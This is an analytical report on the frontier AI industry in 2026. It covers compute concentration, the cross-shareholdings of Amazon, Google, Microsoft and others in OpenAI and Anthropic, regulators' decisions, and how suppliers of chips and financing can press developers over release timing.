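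Meta's AI effort had looked like a failure for months before a preview of Muse Spark 1.3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). About a month earlier, at the end of July 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (Tangermann, 2026) described delays, terrible morale and a company "practically absent" from the frontier. Meta's shares had just fallen by more than 11% in five days after it raised its spending plans.

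Muse Wonder followed on October 12. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, called the new models "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). In independent testing on the rebuilt index, Muse Wonder scored 44, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50 for Gemini 4 Argon. It cost $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, led one of the index's nine tests, but no Meta model ranked in Artificial Analysis's overall top six.

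In a little over a year, Meta went from having no competitive model to being a serious competitor, though not the leader. Few other companies could do the same. Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder, and that it gave away another strong model, Muse Spark Open, three days later. Meta makes no money directly from either. Advertising pays for the models, so Meta can stay at the frontier for as long as its leadership wants, without needing enough AI customers to break even.

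### SpaceXAI and the startups

SpaceXAI started from nothing and rose almost as quickly as Meta recovered. Its Grok-2 model reached the top three of a popular leaderboard within 17 months of the company's founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

Staying there has proved harder. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. Colossus 1 held about half of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is still competing, and plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. But the deal shows how a leader with eager customers can rent a rival's capacity in months instead of spending years building its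 own.

Some earlier startups gave up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and agreed to pay the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment requirements played an important part in all three.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had each raised at least $2 billion by mid-2025. Two billion dollars would cover less than three weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. To train and serve a frontier model with today's methods, both startups would need far more money or a partner with chips. Either could still discover a better training method with small experiments. Safe Superintelligence's lack of a model is little evidence about its research, because the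 company said at its founding that it would not release a product before it had built safe superintelligence.

### Could two developers take most of the world's compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates how their share could rise if they kept growing faster than everyone else. If the two started with 20% of the total and quadrupled their compute every year while the total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year.

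| Years from the start | Combined share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 2.5 | 41% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

Epoch AI rounds these results to a doubling in 2.5 years and a share of about 80% within five. It calls the calculation naïve, and the result is sensitive to the assumptions. For example, if the two developers grew only 15% faster than the total, their share would take about five years to double.

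The trend must end within about 5.6 years, when the share would reach 100%. Once the pair had little of other companies' compute left to take over, their own could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling their compute, global capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Gerut reports a forecast of much slower growth, with technology companies' infrastructure spending rising by about half in 2027, from $790 billion to $1.2 trillion.

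Slower revenue growth could end the trend sooner. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but if growth slows much further, Anthropic will need cheaper chips or more outside money to keep quadrupling its compute. Higher interest rates would make that money more expensive.

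A slowdown would give followers a better chance of catching up, because the leaders' compute would grow more slowly while better algorithms kept reducing the compute needed to match them.

The owners of the chips could also limit the two developers' share. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth. If both kept all of it for themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic could have at most about 65%. To reach 80%, they would need to rent a lot of compute from Google and Meta, which compete with them.

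## Who owns shares in whom

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic and SpaceX. All four also build AI models, so each now profits when a competitor does well. But these shareholdings do not yet reduce the number of companies making their own decisions, because none of the four can appoint a director at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The main shareholders

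Outsiders had been estimating Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic until its listing disclosed exact figures. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which puts Amazon at 14.6% and Google at 13.4% after the offering and a concurrent private sale. The banks' option to buy extra shares lowers both figures slightly. At the offering price, the stakes were worth roughly $220 billion and $200 billion, respectively. Neither stake carries a vote on general matters.

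Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners together bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in the private sale. Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. That leaves about $12.5 billion for the other four combined, less than 1% of the company's $1.5 trillion value.

Two of those four had already agreed to invest in Anthropic. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, those sums would have bought stakes of 1.3% and 2.6%.

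OpenAI's ownership is harder to establish. The company filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, but the filing was confidential (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), so it gave the public no list of shareholders. The last full breakdown dates from the October 2025 restructuring. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) puts Microsoft's share at roughly 27% and that of staff and other investors at 47%, which leaves 26% for the OpenAI Foundation.

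Those percentages are out of date because OpenAI has since issued new shares, which reduce the fraction that existing holders own. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes the largest share issue. If investors received shares for the whole $122 billion, they got 14.3% of the company, and Microsoft's 27% shrank to about 23%. But The Information stressed that the $122 billion consisted of commitments, and that Amazon was paying only $15 billion of its $50 billion at first. If OpenAI has issued no shares for the other $35 billion, Microsoft had about 24%.

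A smaller round followed in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the amount raised at $11 billion, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a figure of $15 billion five days later. Either amount reduces each earlier stake by only about 1% of its size. Microsoft therefore probably owns 23–24% of OpenAI and the Foundation 22–23%, if neither bought more shares. Shares issued to staff or in acquisitions would lower both figures.

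A supposedly leaked table of OpenAI's owners, which spread online in April, shows a higher figure of 25.8% for the Foundation, but it is a poor source. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that the table appears to be a reconstruction from public filings and data on private share sales. At a valuation of $852 billion, 25.8% would be worth about $220 billion, but OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion" after the funding round. The table probably uses percentages from before the round. Versions of it also differ on Nvidia's stake, which is 3.47% in Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* and 3.52% in *Leaked Cap Table* (2026).

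SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, held about 13% of OpenAI after making the last of three $10 billion payments on October 1, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SoftBank's results. The second leaked version gives it 11.73%, but SoftBank's own accounts are a better guide.

The OpenAI Foundation may be able to regain some of the percentage stake it has lost. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares valued at $26.8 billion.

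Google has owned shares in SpaceX since 2015, long before SpaceX had an AI business. That year, Google and the fund manager Fidelity invested $1 billion for a combined stake of just under 10%. Press reports put Google's holding at about 6% at the end of 2025. SpaceX then issued shares to buy xAI and sold more in its June listing, which would have diluted Google's stake to a little under 5%.

| Developer | Holder | Stake | Votes and place on the board | Date and source |
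|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | No general vote; cannot elect a director | Nov 2026, Zinner |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | No general vote; cannot elect a director | Nov 2026, Zinner |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | Under 4% | New shares have no general vote | Nov 2026, estimate from Nolan and Zinner |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Under 3% | New shares have no general vote | Nov 2026, estimate from Nolan and Zinner |
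| Anthropic | AMD | About 0.2% | No general vote | Nov 2026, estimate from Zinner |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | Under 0.1% | No general vote | Nov 2026, estimate from Zinner |
| Anthropic | Micron and TSMC | Under 1% together | No general vote | Nov 2026, estimate from Zinner |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About 9% | At least 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three of seven directors | Nov 2026, estimate from the prospectus |
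| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors | Nov 2026, Zinner |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 23–24% | Cannot appoint a director; gave up its board observer in July 2024 | Nov 2026, estimate from Latsonas and later rounds |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 22–23% | Appoints and removes the directors | Nov 2026, estimate from Latsonas and later rounds |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% | Cannot appoint a director | Nov 2026, 新浪网 |
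| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 3.5% | Cannot appoint a director | Nov 2026, estimate from Bloomberg Law |
| OpenAI | Amazon | 1.8%, or 5.9% if it pays in full | Cannot appoint a director | Nov 2026, estimate from Bloomberg Law |
| OpenAI | Staff and other investors | About 35% | Cannot appoint a director | Nov 2026, remainder |
| SpaceXAI | Alphabet, through SpaceX | A little under 5% | A Google executive joined SpaceX's board in 2015 | June 2026, estimate from press reports |

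Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs do not appear because they have no outside shareholders of their own.

### Rivals on both sides

Amazon owns about 15% of Anthropic and so far perhaps 2% of OpenAI, and it sells its own Nova models. Microsoft owns nearly a quarter of OpenAI and a small share of Anthropic, and it has its own MAI models. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the industry and publishes the open Nemotron models. It also invested in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought that company.

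Google competes most directly with a company it partly owns, since it and Anthropic sell their models to many of the same businesses.

Some shareholdings indirectly link competing developers. In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips and other conditions were met. AMD has since bought shares in Anthropic. If OpenAI exercises the right in full, it will indirectly own a very small share of Anthropic, its main competitor.

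Governments also invest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan lists an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund among Anthropic's backers, and the leaked table shows MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, holding 0.69% of OpenAI.

### What a part-owner stands to gain

Suppose a business is choosing between Gemini and Claude, and the developer it picks will make a $100 profit. If it picks Gemini, Google makes $100. If it picks Claude, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic entitles it to $13.40 of the profit. Winning is therefore worth $86.60 more to Google than losing to Anthropic, compared with $100 if it had no stake. The stake slightly weakens Google's reason to compete, but that reason is still strong.

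The same arithmetic shows which shareholders would lose money if Anthropic held back a dangerous model. Suppose the delay costs Anthropic $1 billion in profit and the customers all go to Google. Google loses $134 million through its stake but gains $1 billion from the customers, a net gain of $866 million. If the customers go to OpenAI instead, Google just loses the $134 million. Amazon loses $146 million in both cases, but if OpenAI gets the business, Amazon recovers about $18 million of that through its OpenAI stake.

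Based on share ownership alone, Amazon has more reason than Google to want Anthropic to release on time. But Google also sells computing power to Anthropic, which would need less of it if a late release left it with fewer customers.

These sums are hypothetical, but investors have already recorded large gains in their accounts. Nolan reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a $50.5 billion increase in the recorded value of Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic for the second quarter. Most of these gains come from a higher estimated value for shares that Amazon still holds, so a fall in Anthropic's value could reverse them.

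Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter ending September 30, about 11% of the total. Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is far too small to make up for losing that business.

SoftBank has no large stake in a rival to offset losses from a setback at OpenAI, and it has borrowed heavily. Its financing costs more than doubled to 462 billion yen between July and September, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026). SoftBank is counting on its investments to gain value faster than its debts accrue interest. It may have more to lose from a long delay than OpenAI's other large shareholders, but it cannot appoint a director to prevent one.

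### Adjusting the concentration index

Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop, in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), set out a way to include such holdings in the concentration index. The plain index assumes that each firm cares only about its own profit. The modified index allows a firm's managers to care about a rival's profit as well. For each such link, it adds

weight × the firm's market share × the rival's market share.

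The weight is how much the firm's managers value a dollar of the rival's profit relative to a dollar of their own firm's. It is 0 for unconnected firms and 1 for fully merged firms.

There are no good market share figures for AI models, so this paragraph uses shares of the five developers' compute instead. Google DeepMind has 25.8%, Anthropic has 19.4%, and the plain index is about 2,219. Google gets 13.4 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's profit, so its weight on Anthropic is 0.134. This adds 0.134 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 67 points, to the index. Anthropic's weight on Google is zero because Anthropic has no stake in Google and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote on how Anthropic is run.

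The modified index is therefore about 2,286, and the effective number of developers falls from 4.5 to 4.4. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, regulators presume a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. The guidelines do not apply that threshold to non-voting stakes, but it gives a sense of scale.

If the shares carried control, the result would be very different:

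| What Google has | Points added | Modified index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% of Anthropic's profits and no votes | 67 | 2,286 | 4.4 |
| 13.4% of the profits and of the votes | 154 | 2,373 | 4.2 |
| All of Anthropic | 1,001 | 3,220 | 3.1 |
| 13.4% of the profits and full control | 3,802 | 6,021 | 1.7 |

The second row assumes that Anthropic's managers weigh each owner's interests in proportion to its votes, and that a single owner with no stake in Google holds the other 86.6%. Anthropic's managers would then give Google's profit a weight of 0.134 / (0.134² + 0.866²), or about 0.17.

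In the last row, a small stake with full control scores far worse than a complete merger because the controlling owner bears only a small share of the losses. If Google controlled Anthropic but owned only 13.4% of it, Google could have Claude turn customers away so that they bought Gemini. Google would bear 13.4 cents of each dollar Anthropic lost and keep every dollar Gemini gained, so it would value its own profit about 7.5 times as highly as Anthropic's. An owner of all of Anthropic would bear the full loss and have less reason to do this. In practice, Anthropic's other shareholders would probably sue, so this row shows an extreme.

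An investor's votes matter far more than the size of its stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the non-voting shares become ordinary voting shares if their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Google, which cannot vote its shares, can therefore sell them to a buyer who could. The founders' special share would still outvote that buyer.

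Google's stake in SpaceX would add roughly another 12 points by the same method, although most of SpaceX's profit may be unrelated to AI. The holdings of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia add nothing, because none of the three is among the five developers or controls OpenAI or Anthropic.

All these results are rough because O'Brien and Salop's index comes from a model in which firms sell similar products and choose how much to produce. AI developers also compete on quality and speed.

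### Whether shared owners change what firms do

The incentive is easy to calculate, but economists disagree about whether managers act on it. Most of the research is about common ownership, in which the same outside investors hold shares in several competitors. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard own several percent or more of most big American companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

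José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu started the modern dispute with *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), a study of US airlines. They calculated the modified index for each route and compared it with fares over time. Fares rose on routes where the airlines' owners came to overlap more. Because something else could have caused both changes, they also looked at BlackRock's purchase of a rival fund manager in 2009, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to any one route. They estimated that common ownership had raised fares by about 3–7%.

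*Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. The modified index combines ownership with market shares, and the paper found that the market shares accounted for the link with prices. The results also depended on assumptions about shareholders' control of airlines in bankruptcy. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereal makers and found that prices were more consistent with firms maximising their own profits than with firms taking account of their shareholders' other investments.

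Another difficulty is explaining how a fund manager's interest would reach the employee who sets a fare. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz (2023) suggest that no one needs to give an order. They found that executives' pay depended less on their own firm's performance where the same investors owned more of the industry, which would give managers less reason to compete hard.

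Research on firms that buy into their rivals is closer to Google's case. Amrita Nain and Yan Wang, in *The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions* (2018), found that prices and profit margins in American manufacturing industries tended to rise after such purchases. But a manufacturer may buy into a rival when it already expects the industry to do well, and many of those stakes carried voting rights. None of this work measures how fast firms develop a product or how carefully they test it. The evidence therefore gives some reason to suspect that these stakes raise prices among AI developers, but very little information about their effect on safety.

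### What competition authorities decided

In January 2025 the FTC, the American competition and consumer protection agency, published a staff report on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic (FTC, 2025). The staff found that the contracts gave the cloud providers a share of the profits, some rights to be consulted, some control or exclusivity rights, and promises by the developers to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud services.

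The staff were concerned that the deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain chips and engineers, make it costlier for OpenAI and Anthropic to change suppliers, and give the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information about companies they compete with. Non-voting shares do not solve the last problem, because access to that information does not depend on votes. The report described possible harms and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

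Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships but did not get as far as assessing whether they harmed competition. It can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another, which is the ability to materially affect its commercial policy. This is the lowest of three levels of control in British law. The higher two are de facto control, where a company in practice determines the other's policy, and a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of votes.

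A stake with more than 25% of the votes usually confers material influence, because it can block resolutions that need a 75% majority. The CMA may also look at stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally at smaller ones. In 2007 the authorities found that the broadcaster BSkyB had material influence over its competitor ITV with a 17.9% stake, because so many other shareholders did not vote. Board seats, contracts and financial dependence can also count towards material influence.

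The CMA reached its three decisions on different grounds:

- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024).** Anthropic was too small in Britain to qualify. Its British turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any relevant British market. The CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024).** The CMA found that Google had not gained material influence through its investment or its supply of computing services.
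- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025).** The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019. A move up to de facto control would have counted as a new merger, but the CMA concluded that this had not happened, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute.

The Microsoft decision is the least reassuring of the three. The authority decided that Microsoft could influence OpenAI but had gained that influence too long ago for a review. It also warned against reading the decision as a finding that the partnership posed no competition concerns. The European Commission had reached a similar result in 2024, when it concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

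The Amazon decision would probably be different on size today, because Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously since 2024 and almost certainly exceeds the current British turnover threshold of £100 million. A new review would then depend on whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's dependence on Amazon's chips and money would support that finding, although Amazon's lack of general votes would weigh against it. Google's stake is just below the level at which the CMA usually starts to take an interest. According to Nolan, a contract capped that stake at 15% before the listing.

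In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won a case against Google's search monopoly, asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would damage its value and its ability to raise money. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic again in 2026, but *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes an inquiry into how the companies treat consumers, not who owns them. 24/7 Wall St. mentions that the agency is also scrutinising large technology companies' AI deals, but doesn't identify a case. No authority has so far made an investor sell its shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

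### Separate decisions, shared interests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still decide separately whether to slow frontier AI development. Google can neither order Anthropic to release a model nor stop it from delaying one. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have no director at OpenAI or Anthropic through whom they could coordinate the two companies' plans.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the main reason for caution. A regulator with access to internal documents found that Microsoft had real influence over OpenAI without a majority of shares or a seat on the board. If Microsoft gained comparable influence over Anthropic, two of the three pace-setters would have to take Microsoft's wishes into account. Its stake in Anthropic, at under 3%, is far too small to give it that influence.

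Overlapping owners could also affect a joint slowdown more than a slowdown by one company. If only OpenAI or Anthropic pauses and loses customers to the other, an investor with shares in both can offset part of its loss. If both pause together, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would each lose on two investments at once, and might also sell less computing power or fewer chips. Google could gain from the same pause because it has a competing model ready to sell.

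## How suppliers of money and compute gain influence

A company without voting rights can still pressure a developer if it controls something the developer cannot quickly replace. A few companies supply OpenAI and Anthropic with both money and compute. In certain circumstances, the suppliers' contracts let them withhold funds, charge higher interest or cancel capacity. Their influence depends on how much the developer needs their money or compute at the time. Since its listing, Anthropic has needed its suppliers' money much less than their chips.

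### Control without votes

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss 2026), a law article on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes formal control, such as board seats and vetoes, from informal control, which comes from supplying what a startup needs. Venture capital firms usually invest in rounds, and their leverage grows as the startup runs out of cash. If an existing investor refuses to join the next round, other investors take it as a bad sign, and the startup struggles to raise money on reasonable terms. The investor can therefore demand a change of strategy, such as an earlier release, in return for more funding.

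Weiss shows with a numerical example that an investor's threat to withdraw can sway even a controller who cares only about society's interests. A startup that is nearly out of cash has a product worth 5 to society. A safety feature would raise that to 15 but make the product less profitable. The investor threatens to withdraw unless the startup releases immediately. Closing down is worth 0, so the controller releases the product without the feature, and society gets 5 instead of 15.

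If the product were worth −5 to society without the feature and 5 with it, the controller would close the company instead, and society would lose the 5. The threat makes a difference unless the product would do net harm even with the feature.

A controller who gives in to financial pressure may therefore be sincere. This matters for mission guardians, the people or bodies with the power to put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter agree that guardians may yield to financial pressure, but they also warn that guardians can damage their own mission by defying investors.

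Weiss's example works only if the startup has no alternative to the investor and the investor is willing to let it fail. Neither condition clearly holds for the largest developers.

### Who owns the chips

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute, probably about two-thirds. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

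A cloud provider has the most influence over an AI developer when it allocates scarce new chips, when a contract is up for renewal, or when the developer has fallen behind on payments. A developer that lost computing capacity would have to slow its research or serve fewer customers until it found a replacement.

A developer can guard against suppliers' influence by using several of them or by owning its hardware. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. That would make it less dependent on cloud providers, but it would still need chipmakers and possibly lenders.

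### Anthropic's compute contracts

Anthropic must pay its three main cloud providers minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Payments are due as the providers deliver the capacity, over terms that end between 2033 and 2036. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the provider seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach.

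These terms make a pause expensive even if no supplier objects, because Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise. They "can walk at any time", according to the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

The contracts with SpaceXAI are more flexible. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could then stop these payments within months in a slowdown, but SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic, could take its chips back just as quickly, for any reason.

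Anthropic would find that capacity hard to replace. It expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is nearly as much as it spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. SpaceXAI's right to cancel may give a supplier more leverage than any other term Anthropic has disclosed, although SpaceXAI would give up about $37 billion a year by canceling.

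Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion for the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. Loans normally carry 9% interest, but those made during a "Breach Period", as the agreement calls it, carry 13%. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion loan left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. Anthropic can avoid the 13% rate by complying with the agreement or by paying the rent from its own cash.

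*Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that a separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and that Broadcom also guaranteed up to $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic defaults on the lease, Broadcom covers the shortfall, according to the news site Forkast. Epoch AI points out that such guarantees make lending cheaper because Broadcom has a longer record and more varied income than Anthropic. Broadcom could therefore raise Anthropic's borrowing costs by declining to guarantee the next deal. But if it pushed Anthropic into default on this lease, it would owe the lenders billions.

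### Money that arrives in stages

Under milestone financing, an investor pays only as the developer meets agreed conditions. Anthropic has had three such arrangements with suppliers, and the conditions differ in how much they would penalise caution.

Google's commitment is the most sensitive to a delayed release. In March 2026 Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion on request until December 2030. Some of the money is tied to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months, and Google can defer that portion if revenue falls short. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded these targets, but it blacked them out in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay would make it miss one.

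Amazon's and AMD's investment conditions concern hardware. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic receives and deploys its chips. A broad slowdown in which Anthropic took fewer chips could breach these conditions, but holding back a finished model would not do so directly.

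An investor that is also a customer may have another way to collect its money. Before the listing, Amazon held $6.2 billion in older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they matured, Amazon could recover them by withholding payments it owed Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Some of Amazon's loans have since converted into shares, so this right probably covers less debt than it did.

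A developer can best protect itself against milestone financing by getting the cash early. Anthropic did this at its listing, when Google and AMD bought shares that counted towards the money they had already promised. Zinner calculates that these purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional money into cash, while up to $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD remained conditional.

### How long Anthropic's cash would last

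Anthropic's final prospectus put its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The company expected to net about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, bringing its total to $248 billion, including the $131 billion it already had.

Without revenue or new financing, $248 billion in cash would cover three and a half years of commitments at $70.7 billion a year, but the bills will grow. If the $829 billion due after the first year were spread evenly until April 2036, when the Amazon contract ends, Anthropic would owe about $98 billion a year over that period, and the cash would last 2.8 years in total.

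Anthropic also has to pay staff and other costs. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which implies total costs of about $15 billion. Almost $10 billion of that is for compute, so the other costs are about $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion a year. The table includes these costs and assumes that all conditional financing has stopped.

| Annual revenue | Cash lasts if commitments stay at $70.7 billion a year | Cash lasts if they rise to $98 billion after the first year |
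|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |
| $34 billion (half the third-quarter rate) | 4.4 years | 3.3 years |
| $68 billion (the third-quarter rate) | 10.9 years | 5.5 years |

These figures are rough. Many payments are due well before 2036, which would use up the cash sooner. But Anthropic could cancel some contracts and would probably cut other costs if its revenue collapsed.

The remaining $12.5 billion from Google and AMD would pay for about two months of commitments at the first-year rate. Adding Amazon's $15 billion and Broadcom's $42 billion brings the conditional money to $69.5 billion, or about a year's worth. Anthropic could therefore turn down a demand from any one of these financiers and remain solvent for years. It could also afford the 90-day delay that Sharma asks boards to consider, since losing a whole quarter's revenue would cost about $17 billion, or 7% of its cash.

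So Weiss's assumption that a startup has no cash doesn't fit Anthropic at the end of 2026. The company is more vulnerable over chips than over cash, because it needs ever more chips to keep up with its rivals and cannot always buy them quickly.

OpenAI is more exposed to an investor who declines to join the next round. It still relies on private funding, its losses are much larger than Anthropic's, and Amazon at first paid only part of its promised investment. A refusal by Microsoft or SoftBank would also worry other investors, who might assume that a large shareholder knew something they did not. OpenAI's main defences are having many investors and raising money well before it needs it. A stock market listing would let it sell shares to many more investors, though a fall in the share price would make new money more expensive.

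### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019–2026

Microsoft's contractual rights over OpenAI have changed as OpenAI has found other suppliers. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and again in April 2026.

| | 2019–2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
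| Hosting and sales | Microsoft had an exclusive licence, though OpenAI could also sell its own products | Azure, Microsoft's cloud, kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface until 2032 or AGI | OpenAI can sell through any cloud, but its products normally ship first on Azure |
| Rights to models | Covered only technology developed before AGI | Extended to technology developed after AGI | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
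| Revenue share | OpenAI paid Microsoft | Each paid the other | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |
| Microsoft's return on its investment | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |

AGI here means artificial general intelligence.

In its early years OpenAI had few places other than Microsoft to get supercomputers, and Microsoft obtained broad rights. Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, lists a right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected Microsoft's commercial use of the technology. Delaying an important model could plausibly be such a decision. However, a right to take part is weaker than a veto. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified that the agreements gave the company access to technology but not operational control (Redmond Channel Partner,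 2026).

Microsoft also took a risk. It could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so its own AI teams did not get one. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Nadella testified that this meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he therefore wanted access to OpenAI's intellectual property.

A licence to a developer's technology lets a supplier survive a break with the developer. In 2023 Nadella told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all the IP rights and all the capability", as The American Bazaar recalled in its trial coverage. Those rights made it easier for Microsoft to threaten to leave, since its products could keep running on OpenAI's existing models. A licence could also weaken a developer's safety decision if it let the supplier release a model the developer wanted to hold back. To prevent this, the developer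 can exclude unreleased models from the licence or set an end date.

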